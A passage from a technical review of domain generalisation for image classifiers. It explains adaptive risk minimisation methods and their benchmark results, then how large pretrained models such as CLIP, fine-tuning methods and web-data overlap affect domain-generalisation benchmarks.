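5. Predict the label of each $x_k$ with $g(x_k;\theta')$ and compute the loss against the true label $y_k$.
6. Update both sets of parameters, $(\theta,\phi)\leftarrow(\theta,\phi)-\eta\,\nabla_{(\theta,\phi)}\sum_k \ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),y_k\big)$.
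7. Return to step 2 until training ends.

When deployed, the model carries out step 4 on a batch from the new domain and then predicts with $\theta'$. The gradient in step 6 passes through $h$, so it measures how a small change in $\theta$ or $\phi$ would have changed the adaptation and therefore the predictions. In practice, each update uses one batch from each of several domains, which gives a steadier gradient.

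Steps 5 and 6 use the training users' labels, but step 4 does not. Training needs the labels to measure whether the adaptation helped, but a new user supplies none, so $h$ has to learn to work without them. If $h$ received the labels in training, it could pass them on to $g$, and the loss would fall without the model learning anything useful. Methods that learn from a few labelled examples prevent this by adapting to one set of examples and measuring the loss on another. Zhang and colleagues can use the same $K$ inputs for both because $h$ does not receive the labels. In use, the model also adapts to the same inputs it has to classify.

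In the made-up blood-cell task, lymphocytes cluster around 6 and other cells around 2, plus a constant that differs between patients. Suppose $h$ sets the border between the types at the batch mean plus a number $b$, and a quarter of every patient's cells are lymphocytes. For an unshifted patient, the mean is 3 and the best border is 4. For a patient whose readings are all 2 units higher, the mean is 5 and the best border is 6. Training on labelled patients will therefore give $b=1$, which also works for new patients with any shift.

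The rule will fail for a patient with a different mix of cells. If three quarters of an unshifted patient's cells are lymphocytes, the mean is 5 and the rule puts the border at 6, in the middle of the lymphocytes. The model has learned to adapt only to the kind of difference present between its training domains.

### Three ways to adapt

Zhang and colleagues built three methods on this scheme, which differ in the adaptation model $h$.

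ARM-CML, short for contextual meta-learning, summarises the batch in a vector called the context. A context network $f_{\text{cont}}$ turns each input into a vector, and the method averages these vectors:

$$c=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_{\text{cont}}(x_k;\phi),\qquad \hat y_k=f_{\text{pred}}(x_k,c;\theta)$$

The prediction network $f_{\text{pred}}$ receives both the single image and the context. In the experiments, the context was the same size as an image, so the network could receive it as extra colour channels.

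Suppose one entry of the context network's output is 1 for a "2" without a loop and 0 for everything else. If a user's 50 characters include four such 2s, this entry averages 0.08. The prediction network can then learn to read the ambiguous shape as "a" whenever the entry is above zero. Nobody has to specify that loops matter, because training adjusts the context network towards whatever summary lowers the loss. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe the method as an extension of marginal transfer. The kernel mean used in marginal transfer is also an average over a domain's inputs, but its features are fixed in advance.

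ARM-BN applies to networks with batch-normalisation layers. At test time, it does the same as batch-normalisation adaptation, but it differs in training, where every batch comes from a single domain. The adaptation model has no parameters of its own, and the method takes very little extra code.

The earlier channel, with a mean of 10 in clear images and 6 in foggy ones, shows why single-domain batches matter. A mixed training batch has a mean of 8, so the network learns from clear images above the mean and foggy images below it. In use, a batch of only foggy images has a mean of 6, so normalisation puts these images at the centre, where the network saw few images during training. ARM-BN trains on single-domain batches, so both kinds of image are at the centre during training as well.

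ARM-LL, where LL stands for learned loss, takes one gradient step on the prediction model. Tent does something similar, but it always minimises entropy. ARM-LL trains a small loss network $f_{\text{loss}}$ that turns the model's output for each input into a number, and it steps in the direction that makes these numbers smaller:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\lVert v\rVert_2,\qquad v_k=f_{\text{loss}}\big(g(x_k;\theta);\phi\big)$$

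Zhang and colleagues used a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1. The learned loss uses no labels and doesn't have to measure anything meaningful. Training shapes it so that steps that reduce it also tend to reduce the real loss. The method comes from research on robots that learn to imitate people.

### Digits, handwriting and corrupted images

The main experiments used four collections of images:

- Rotated MNIST has handwritten digits at 14 angles from 0 to 130 degrees, and each angle is a domain. The training set has 7,560 images for each of the three smallest angles but only 108 for each of the two largest. The test uses the same angles, so this is subpopulation shift.
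- FEMNIST has letters and digits in 62 classes, and each writer is a domain. Training used 262 people and the test used 35 others.
- CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C (a smaller version of ImageNet-C) have corrupted photographs, and each type of corruption at each severity is a domain. Training used 56 of these and the test 22 others, most of them different types, such as fog and motion blur.

In the usual tests on corrupted images, including Tent's, models are trained without corrupted images, so their scores are not comparable with these. Each cell in the table gives the worst-domain accuracy, then the average across domains, in percent. The figures come from the final version of the paper.

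| Method | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.5 / 93.6 | 62.4 / 79.1 | 54.1 / 70.4 | 20.3 / 41.9 |
| Equal sampling of domains | 80.3 / 95.1 | 65.7 / 80.3 | same as ERM | same as ERM |
| Group DRO | 79.9 / 94.9 | 57.5 / 76.5 | 49.3 / 65.7 | 14.2 / 31.6 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 78.8 / 94.9 | 65.4 / 81.7 | 53.9 / 69.8 | 20.4 / 40.9 |
| MMD alignment | 82.4 / 95.3 | 62.4 / 79.8 | 52.2 / 69.5 | 19.7 / 40.1 |
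| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 78.0 / 94.4 | 65.7 / 80.0 | 60.6 / 70.9 | 26.5 / 42.8 |
| Test-time training | 81.1 / 95.4 | 68.6 / 84.2 | 61.5 / 71.7 | 27.6 / 37.7 |
| ARM-CML | 88.0 / 96.3 | 70.9 / 86.4 | 61.2 / 70.3 | 29.1 / 43.3 |
| ARM-BN | 83.3 / 95.6 | 64.5 / 83.2 | 61.7 / 72.4 | 28.3 / 43.3 |
| ARM-LL | 88.9 / 96.9 | 67.0 / 84.3 | 61.2 / 72.5 | 25.4 / 35.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ARM methods improve both worst-case and average accuracy on all four collections. This holds for the best ARM method in each column, but no single method comes first in all of them. ARM-LL averaged six points lower than ERM on Tiny ImageNet-C. On FEMNIST, ARM-BN had lower worst-case accuracy than test-time training and even equal sampling. With three entries, ARM also has three chances to come first, and on CIFAR-10-C its worst-case lead over test-time training is 0.2 points, which is within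 the noise.

The gains are clearest on rotated digits and handwriting. On FEMNIST, ARM-CML beat ERM by 8.5 points in the worst domain and 7.3 on average. It beat test-time training, the best of the other methods, by about two points on both measures.

Group DRO did badly on everything except the rotated digits, with a worst-case accuracy on FEMNIST nearly five points below ERM's. A likely reason, which Zhang and colleagues mention, is that it was developed for tests that use the same groups as training. The rotated digits meet this condition, but the tests with new writers or new corruptions do not. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that adversarial alignment may work less well with tens or hundreds of domains than with the usual four to six.

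Domain-adversarial training can do better if it also trains on unlabelled inputs from the test domain, as in its original use for domain adaptation. Zhang (2021), in *Adaptation Based Approaches to Distribution Shift Problems*, tested this by retraining the network for every test domain and found that ARM-CML was still more accurate.

### Adapting, and training to adapt

Unlike ERM, ARM adapts in use and is trained to do so. For ARM-BN, the experiments separate the effects of these two changes by including batch-normalisation adaptation, which makes the same adjustment to a network trained on mixed batches, drawn from all the domains at once. For ARM-CML and ARM-LL, Zhang and colleagues trained versions with the same parts on mixed batches. The table shows how many points each change added to worst-case and average accuracy.

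| Change | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ERM to batch-normalisation adaptation | +3.5 / +0.8 | +3.3 / +0.9 | +6.5 / +0.5 | +6.2 / +0.9 |
| From batch-normalisation adaptation to ARM-BN | +5.3 / +1.2 | −1.2 / +3.2 | +1.1 / +1.5 | +1.8 / +0.5 |
| From mixed to single-domain batches, context network | +24.5 / +6.2 | +9.1 / +4.8 | +2.4 / +0.7 | +2.8 / +0.8 |
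| From mixed to single-domain batches, learned loss | +9.0 / +1.9 | +2.9 / +3.5 | +0.3 / +1.2 | +3.8 / +3.1 |

On corrupted images, most of ARM-BN's improvement in the worst domain comes from adaptation, which needs no special training, but most of its improvement in average accuracy on handwriting comes from training. This makes sense because replacing a channel's mean and variance directly repairs some of the damage from fog or noise, whereas a network has to learn which features of a person's handwriting help to tell a "2" from an "a".

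The context network depends most on single-domain batches. When trained without them, its worst-case accuracy on rotated digits was 63.5%, 11 points below ERM's. Large batches drawn from all the domains have nearly the same average, so the prediction network cannot learn what different contexts mean. At test time, it then receives the context of a single angle, unlike any it received in training.

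Some of ARM's gain on rotated digits may come from its sampling. ARM chooses each training domain equally often, which gives the rare angles more weight. Equal sampling alone raised ERM's worst-case accuracy from 74.5% to 80.3%. Equal sampling cannot explain ARM's results on the corrupted images, because those training domains are all the same size.

The relative contributions of adaptation and training also changed between versions of the paper. In the February 2021 preprint, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 69.8% for ERM, 79.4% with batch-normalisation adaptation and 80.9% for ARM-BN, so adaptation appeared to add 9.6 points and training 1.5. In the final version, the figures are 70.4%, 70.9% and 72.4%, so training still adds 1.5 points but adaptation adds only 0.5.

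In the preprint, the worst-domain accuracies were 49.6%, 62.5% and 71.1%, with an apparent gain of 8.6 points from training. In the final version, that gain is 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to rewritten code, more tuning of all the methods and a common computing set-up. ARM-BN was also the best method for the worst writer on FEMNIST in the preprint, with an accuracy of 72.6%, but its accuracy in the final version is 64.5%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The ranking of the three ARM methods is therefore not reliable, although the best of them outperformed the earlier methods in both versions.

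### One input at a time

A new user may want the first character recognised before writing another 49. ARM-CML can handle a stream of inputs by keeping a running average of the context. After $t$ inputs with average context $c$, a new input $x$ changes it to

$$c\leftarrow\frac{t}{t+1}\,c+\frac{1}{t+1}\,f_{\text{cont}}(x;\phi)$$

and the model then predicts the label of $x$ with the new context. ARM-BN updates its means and variances in a similar way. Neither method has to store past inputs, and after $K$ inputs both have the same information as they would have from a batch of $K$.

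On Tiny ImageNet-C, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with batches of 100 came close to their usual accuracy after fewer than 50 images. On rotated digits, models trained with batches of 50 needed fewer than ten images. A digit's angle is easy to see, so a few examples establish the domain. The ambiguous "a" needed more examples, because the user had to write some 2s and other a's first.

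Both methods keep the weights fixed, and the running averages do not depend on the predicted labels. A wrong prediction therefore cannot reinforce itself, as it can when Tent trains on its own predictions. But the average counts every past input equally, so it changes slowly when the domain changes. After 1,000 images from clear days, 50 foggy ones make up less than 5% of it. Zhang and colleagues mention the alternative of counting recent inputs more heavily, but did not test it.

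Batches that mix domains cause a similar problem. An office scanner may receive forms from a dozen people, and a context averaged over all the forms describes none of the writers. Before the model can adapt, someone has to sort the forms by writer, or at least know where one writer's forms end and the next one's begin.

### Where the training domains come from

ARM also needs many labelled domains. It learns how to adapt by comparing domains, so each domain is like a single example, and a model with only a few can overfit to them. A hospital group with four sites, for instance, would have plenty of images but only four domains. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose problems with many more domains than the usual three to six. Handwriting suits the method well because the data often come with a record of who wrote each character.

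If nobody has recorded the domains, it may be possible to infer them. For the rotated digits, Zhang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. Part of the code was a variable with 12 possible values. The reconstruction also received the digit's label, so the variable was free to represent something else, and it came to represent the rotation. They then trained ARM-CML with the 12 values as domains. The results in the preprint, in percent, were:

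| Method | Worst domain | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.3 | 93.6 |
| Test-time training | 81.1 | 95.4 |
| ARM-CML, inferred domains | 81.7 | 95.2 |
| ARM-CML, true domains | 88.7 | 96.7 |

The inferred domains gave about half the improvement that the true domains did. This is an easy case, since rotation is the most obvious difference between images of the same digit. In photographs from several hospitals, an autoencoder might group the images by body size or camera angle, and adapting to those groups might not help with a new hospital.

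The choice of domains can also make the problem too easy. In group DRO's tests, such as Waterbirds, all the images in a group have the same label. If these groups served as domains, every batch would contain only waterbirds or only landbirds, and an ARM model could learn to predict one label for the whole batch. It would score well on such a test but be of little use on an ordinary mixture of birds. Zhang and colleagues avoided these datasets for this reason.

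For cases with neither domains nor batches, Zhang proposed a method called MEMO. It makes several altered copies of a single test image, averages the model's predictions on them, and takes a gradient step that reduces the entropy of this average before classifying the original. It works with many existing models without changing how they are trained. Zhang reports that it outperformed test-time training on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version. But MEMO cannot replace ARM in the handwriting example, because one ambiguous character contains no information about how its writer forms other characters.

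### Mixed results on real shifts

Zhang and colleagues also tested ARM-BN on the five WILDS tasks that classify or rate images. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Measure | ERM | Batch-normalisation adaptation | ARM-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | 70.3 | 88.6 | 87.2 |
| Treated cells, new experiments | Accuracy | 29.9 | 20.0 | 31.2 |
| Animals, new cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 13.8 | 23.2 |
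| Land use, later years | Accuracy in worst region | 32.3 | 30.2 | 24.6 |
| Wealth, new countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural areas | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

ARM-BN clearly beat ERM on the tumours and slightly on the treated cells. Its lead on wealth, which the model estimates from satellite images, was far smaller than the variation between runs. ARM-BN did much worse than ERM on the animals and land use.

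Training for adaptation did not produce the large gain on the tumour slides. Replacing the stored statistics of an ordinary network raised its accuracy by 18 points, and ARM-BN, which is trained to adapt, was 1.4 points less accurate than the network with replaced statistics. According to Zhang, earlier research suggests that hospitals' slides differ mainly in how laboratories stain the tissue. Staining changes the colours of a whole slide, and normalisation can remove much of that change.

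Training the network to adapt made more difference on the cell images. The task is to recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, using microscope images from separate experiments. Temperature, humidity and chemical concentrations vary slightly between experiments and affect the images. Replacing the statistics of an ordinary network lowered its accuracy by ten points. ARM-BN, which trains the network for this replacement, scored one point higher than the ordinary network did without it.

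The mix of classes may explain much of the difference between tasks. In the cell data, each training experiment has one sample for every treatment, and the tumour data have equal numbers of images with and without tumours. If the mix of classes is the same everywhere, a change in a channel's mean must come from the stain or the laboratory, and removing it is safe. Camera traps differ in which animals pass by as well as in light and background. A camera at a waterhole may photograph mostly zebras, and normalising its images can remove the evidence for zebras, as in the earlier example of a batch of dogs.

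That would explain the fall from 31.0 to 13.8 with plain adaptation on the animal images. ARM-BN recovered about half of the loss, probably because its training batches also came from single cameras with their own mixes of animals. If this explanation is right, the tumour result overstates the benefit of adaptation, since a working hospital does not supply slides with equal numbers of healthy and cancerous samples.

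The land use result is harder to explain. ARM-BN scored 5.6 points lower than plain adaptation, so the special training itself hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different problems need different methods. They did not report WILDS results for ARM-CML, their strongest method on handwriting.

### What the Colored MNIST result shows

The version of ARM that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested in DomainBed was ARM-CML. With training-domain validation, it averaged 56.2% on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label varies by domain. The other thirteen methods all scored between 51.4% and 52.1%. The average hides large differences between the three test domains:

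| Colour matches label in test domain | Colour matches label in training domains | ERM | ARM-CML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% and 10% | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | 72.9% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 90% and 80% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

The shape of the digit gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain, so a model that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. ARM scored 82.0%, so it must have used colour effectively.

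It could do this because the unlabelled images reveal how far to trust colour. If colour matches the label with probability $q$, then colour and shape point to the same label with probability

$$0.75\,q+0.25\,(1-q)$$

Colour and shape agree in 65% of images in the domain where colour is right 80% of the time, and in 30% of images in the domain where it is right 10% of the time. In a batch of 64 images, chance moves these rates by only about six points, so a context network can easily tell the two domains apart. The prediction network can then follow colour in the first domain and predict the opposite of what colour suggests in the second. ERM has to use one rule for both. Colour is right 45% of the time in the pooled data, which makes it almost useless to ERM, so ERM relies on shape.

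In the first row of the table, colour and shape agree on 70% of the test images, close to the 65% of one training domain. The model applies the rule it learned in that domain, and colour is even more reliable in the test images than it was there. Zhang and colleagues attribute ARM's success to the model changing its decision rule to suit the domain.

The explanation does not cover the last row, where ARM did no better than ERM. Colour was a good guide in both training domains, so training did not push the model to learn a rule for reversed colours. A test batch in which colour and shape agree only 30% of the time contains evidence of the reversal, but the model had not learned to use it. Even with settings chosen on the test domain, ARM scored 27.9% on the reversed colours, slightly below ERM and far below IRM.

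The result is evidence that a model can benefit from an unstable feature if its training domains show how the feature varies and a batch shows which case applies, but not that ARM resists spurious correlations in general. A model that ignored colour would be safer when the colours are reversed, but it would lose the extra accuracy in the other two domains.

ARM's lead over ERM also depends on the rule for choosing settings. With leave-one-domain-out validation, the two were nearly equal, at 36.8% for ARM and 36.7% for ERM. Each model compared under this rule was trained on only one domain, so it could not learn from differences between domains.

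ARM was less successful on DomainBed's five collections of photographs and drawings. It was within a point of ERM on PACS, VLCS and TerraIncognita, 1.7 points behind on OfficeHome and 5.4 behind on DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues had reason to expect little from these collections, because the labelling rule hardly varies between their domains. ARM also had little information to adapt with, because there were few training domains and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used batches of only eight images. DomainNet has 345 classes, so the average of eight images probably depends more on which objects they show than on their style.

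## From 2021: Large pretrained models and what they did to the benchmarks

The networks that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared were pretrained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was pretrained on hundreds of millions of images from the web and their accompanying text. Researchers began to use CLIP and similar models as the starting point for domain generalisation, and scores on the standard benchmarks rose sharply. The models may have become better at coping with new domains, or they may have already seen the benchmarks' domains in their web data.

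### Classifying images with text

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors of the same length. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The trained model can then classify images into any list of classes. To tell dogs from guitars, one gives the text encoder the sentences "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a guitar" and compares their vectors with that of the image:

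$$P(y=c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(I,T_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(I,T_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $I$ is the vector of image $x$, $T_c$ is the vector of the sentence for class $c$, and $\tau$ is usually 0.01. Because $\tau$ is so small, slight differences in cosine have a large effect on the probabilities. If the cosine is 0.30 for the dog and 0.27 for the guitar, the model gives "dog" a probability of 95%. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

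The other option is fine-tuning, which continues CLIP's training on labelled images from the benchmark's training domains. Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, compared several ways of doing this. The table shows their results beside those of a ResNet-50 that Cha and colleagues trained in the ordinary way (ERM) in 2021. All scores are percentage accuracies on unseen domains.

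| Model | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM (2021) | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 96.2 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 33.8 | 56.2 | 70.1 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | 97.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 76.4 |
| CLIP, CLIPood | 97.3 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 60.0 | 63.4 | 78.3 |
| CLIP, CLIPood and GuiDG (2025) | 97.3 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 78.7 |

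CLIP beat the ResNet-50 by six points on average without training on any images from these collections. It did worse only on TerraIncognita, the animal photographs from camera traps, where it was 14 points behind. Within DomainNet, its accuracy ranged from 82.9% on photographs to 13.7% on quick line drawings.

Li, Min and colleagues' method, GuiDG, replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned separately for each training domain. A small extra module weights each domain's vectors separately for each image. This added only 0.3 points to the average of CLIPood, a fine-tuning method from 2023. Most of the 14.5-point rise since 2021 therefore came from CLIP itself and from careful fine-tuning. CLIP's image encoder here is also a newer kind of network than ResNet-50, so the gain from CLIP may not be due entirely to its training data.

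Other models have scored higher on some of the collections. For example, HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* lists 65.5% for a larger version of CLIP, and HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* lists 69.6% for a method built on a different network.

### How fine-tuning can lose robustness

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove much of CLIP's advantage. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) used an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images. It averaged 71.5% zero-shot on the same five benchmarks, but only 65.5% after fine-tuning with ERM, barely above the ResNet-50 from 2021. Fine-tuning improved accuracy only on TerraIncognita. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers recommended, so ERM might have reduced accuracy less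 with smaller training steps.

One explanation, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2022, is that fine-tuning often starts with a new, untrained final layer. Its errors cause needless changes to the pretrained features, and these changes can erase information useful in another domain.

Suppose a network has one feature that responds to dogs in photographs and another that responds to dogs in drawings, both with a strength of 1. A new final layer multiplies both by the same weight $v$, which starts at 0, and the score for any dog should be 1. Setting $v=1$ would solve the task for both styles. But if all the training images are photographs and training changes every parameter at once, in small steps, the weight and the photograph feature grow together until their product is 1, with $v$ at about 0.79 and the feature at about 1.27. No training image activates the drawing feature, so it stays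 at 1, and a drawing of a dog scores only about 0.79.

Kumar and colleagues' method, LP-FT, trains the final layer alone before training the whole network. In the example, $v$ would reach 1 while the features stayed fixed, so no error would remain to distort them. In Teterwak and colleagues' tests, however, LP-FT averaged 66.3%, less than a point above ERM and well below zero-shot CLIP. Most of the damage in those tests therefore seems to have had another cause.

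WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, repairs the model after fine-tuning. It averages the weights of the original model with those of the fine-tuned one:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The two models must have the same architecture. This is easy to arrange with CLIP because the text vectors $T_c$ can serve as the final layer from the start.

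If a model's scores were a linear function of its weights, averaging two models' weights would also average their scores. Suppose that for a drawing of a dog, the original model scores "dog" 2 points above "cat", and the fine-tuned model scores "cat" 1 point above "dog". With $\alpha=0.5$, the averaged model scores "dog" half a point above "cat". If the fine-tuned model has learned something new and is more confident about it than the original, the averaged model gives the fine-tuned model's answer instead. Deep networks are not linear in their weights, but the approximation can be good if fine-tuning has changed the weights only a little.

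WiSE-FT averaged 76.4% in the first table, more than six points above zero-shot CLIP, and beat it on all five collections. Within DomainNet, however, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 76.8% on clip art but fell from 82.9% to 81.7% on photographs. MIRO, which penalises changes to the pretrained features, gained more on clip art, reaching 79.7%, but lost more on photographs, falling to 79.2%.

Teterwak and colleagues used the same pretrained network for every method, so their comparison gives cleaner evidence that weight averaging helps. SWAD and MPA, which both average weights, scored 72.2% and 73.6%. SWAD beat ERM by 6.7 points, compared with 2.7 when Cha and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50. Averaging may therefore help more when fine-tuning could damage more of what the model learned in pretraining.

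### Retraining CLIP without drawings

In most benchmarks the "new" domain is a style such as sketches or paintings. A network trained only on photographs has to generalise to these styles, but CLIP may not, because it was trained on images from the web, which include many sketches and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested how much this matters by training new CLIP models on images in a single style.

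They removed near-duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images. They then labelled 19,000 of these by hand, along with 12,000 images from the usual test sets. An image counted as natural if it kept the fine texture of real objects, and as a rendition if its textures were simple or flat, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Collages and other unclear cases formed a separate class.

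Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest of the images. They made the classifiers strict enough that 98% of the images accepted in a check were correct. This produced one set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. At least 7.9% of the web images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet.

Each model in the next table is a CLIP model trained from scratch on 57 million images. The scores are average accuracies, in percent, on five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions, after the classifiers removed test images of the wrong kind.

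| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. Both models had the same amount of training data, so the difference must come from the kinds of image. Accuracy on natural images hardly changed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On most of the rendition tests, the model trained on natural images was consistently about 40% as accurate as a model trained on the same number of random web images.

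An earlier study by some of the same researchers had seemed to dispel this suspicion, because CLIP still generalised well when trained without images that closely resembled the test images. But the new classifiers identified at least 6.4% of the remaining training images, about 11 million, as renditions. Removing the closest matches had therefore done little to make this kind of image unfamiliar to CLIP.

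The model trained on natural images did generalise somewhat, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the results to hold for larger datasets and other kinds of domain, but they tested only this shift and trained on far fewer images than the original CLIP did.

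Collecting very broad training data is a real remedy for distribution shift, since someone who needs to classify sketches does not care whether a model generalises to them or has already seen millions of them. But a high PACS score from a model trained this way is weak evidence of how it will perform on a domain that is rare on the web, such as images from a new medical scanner. CLIP's poor zero-shot accuracy on camera-trap images illustrates this risk.

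*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that PACS and VLCS are too small to train a network from scratch. Any test on them therefore has to start from pretrained weights, which may contain information about the test domain. The paper recommends weights from self-supervised training, which uses no human labels and leaked less of this information in its experiments. However, the pretraining data may still include images similar to those in the test domain.

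The same question arises in segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews over 40 methods, most of which train on computer-generated street scenes and test on real ones. Older methods tried to extract general features from the artificial scenes. Newer ones start from a large pretrained model and try to preserve what it learned in pretraining. But a model pretrained on web photographs has already been trained on images of real streets. Schwonberg and Gottschalk criticise older methods for using real photographs as extra training data, which they say sidesteps the problem domain generalisation is supposed to solve.

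### Sorting test images by how well CLIP knows them

Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training data. Teterwak and colleagues left the pretrained model alone and divided the test images instead. Before any fine-tuning, they calculated an alignment score for each image, which is the cosine between its vector and the vector of the sentence that names its correct class:

$$\text{alignment}(x,y)=\cos(I,T_y)$$

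They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because too many had the wrong label, and images above 0.4, because these often contained the class name as text. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if they scored above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if they scored below it. The accuracy of fine-tuned models began to climb at roughly that score.

They then fine-tuned the model with each method on the full training domains and tested it on the two groups separately. For comparison, they trained a model on images from all the domains, including the test domain. The results are percentages averaged over the five collections.

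| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

The alignment score, measured before fine-tuning, strongly predicted which images the model would classify correctly afterwards. Accuracy was close to zero for some of the lowest scores and nearly perfect for the highest. Teterwak and colleagues also searched LAION-400M for the image most similar to each test image, but this similarity was a much weaker predictor. The model must therefore have learned to connect similar images with the right word, not just have seen them in training.

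Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features instead of learning new ones that generalise, but the figures support a weaker claim. CLIPood improved on zero-shot CLIP by 9.0 points on the poorly aligned images and by 5.7 on the others, so it learned something useful for the poorly aligned ones. Some of the larger gain may be a selection effect, since the poorly aligned images are those on which the original model did badly.

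Poor alignment also does not prove that the model had never seen anything similar. In most of the collections, objects with low alignment scores tended to be smaller, such as a car in front of a historic building. Such pictures are hard for any model, and even the one trained on the test domain scored 15 points lower on the poorly aligned group than on the well-aligned one.

TerraIncognita accounts for most of the remaining gap. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the model trained on the test domain scored 83.2%. On the other four collections, CLIPood averaged 66.4% and the other model 74.0%, with CLIPood ahead on OfficeHome. Domain generalisation therefore works better on everyday objects than the overall average suggests, but it remains very poor on camera-trap images.

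On the poorly aligned images, a combination of MIRO and MPA did as well as CLIPood, which came out a year after them.

### Accuracy on the line

Large models also fit a pattern that researchers had observed before CLIP became common in this field. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that a model's accuracy on familiar data often predicts its accuracy on shifted data very well. The pattern held across network designs, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training times. It appeared on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on the satellite and animal images in WILDS. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from a new hospital.

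The relation is close to a straight line once each accuracy $A$ has gone through the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi^{-1}$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}})+b$$

With $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, for example, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar data would have 69% on shifted data, and one with 97.7% would have 93.3%. On a benchmark like this, anything that improves accuracy on familiar data also improves it on shifted data, as a larger network did in DomainBed.

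Researchers call a model effectively robust if it lies above the line for ordinary models, meaning that it does better on shifted data than ordinary models with the same accuracy on familiar data. CLIP became known for this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested their retrained models for effective robustness, using networks trained on ImageNet to draw the line. The model trained without renditions was as effectively robust as one trained on ordinary web data on new sets of natural images, but much less so on renditions.

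### When a benchmark rewards the shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the line reveals a fault in the benchmarks. If models that use every correlation in the training data also do best in the test domain, the test domain cannot contain a shift that makes those correlations harmful. If they are right, the pattern does not show that developers can make models robust simply by making them more accurate, or that spurious correlations do little harm in practice.

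A variant of Colored MNIST shows how this happens. Suppose the shape of a digit gives the right label for 75% of images in every domain, and its colour does so for 90% in training. Now take a range of models that follow the colour on a share $s$ of the images, chosen at random, and the shape on the rest. If the colour is right in a fraction $q$ of the test images, their accuracies are

$$A_{\text{training}}=0.75+0.15\,s,\qquad A_{\text{test}}=0.75+(q-0.75)\,s$$

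If $q$ is 0.8, colour is less reliable than in training, but models that rely on it more still score higher in both domains. The benchmark therefore shows accuracy on the line and rewards the shortcut. If $q$ is 0.6, relying more on colour raises training accuracy and lowers test accuracy, so the two become negatively correlated. The benchmark can reveal which models depend on colour only if $q$ is below 0.75.

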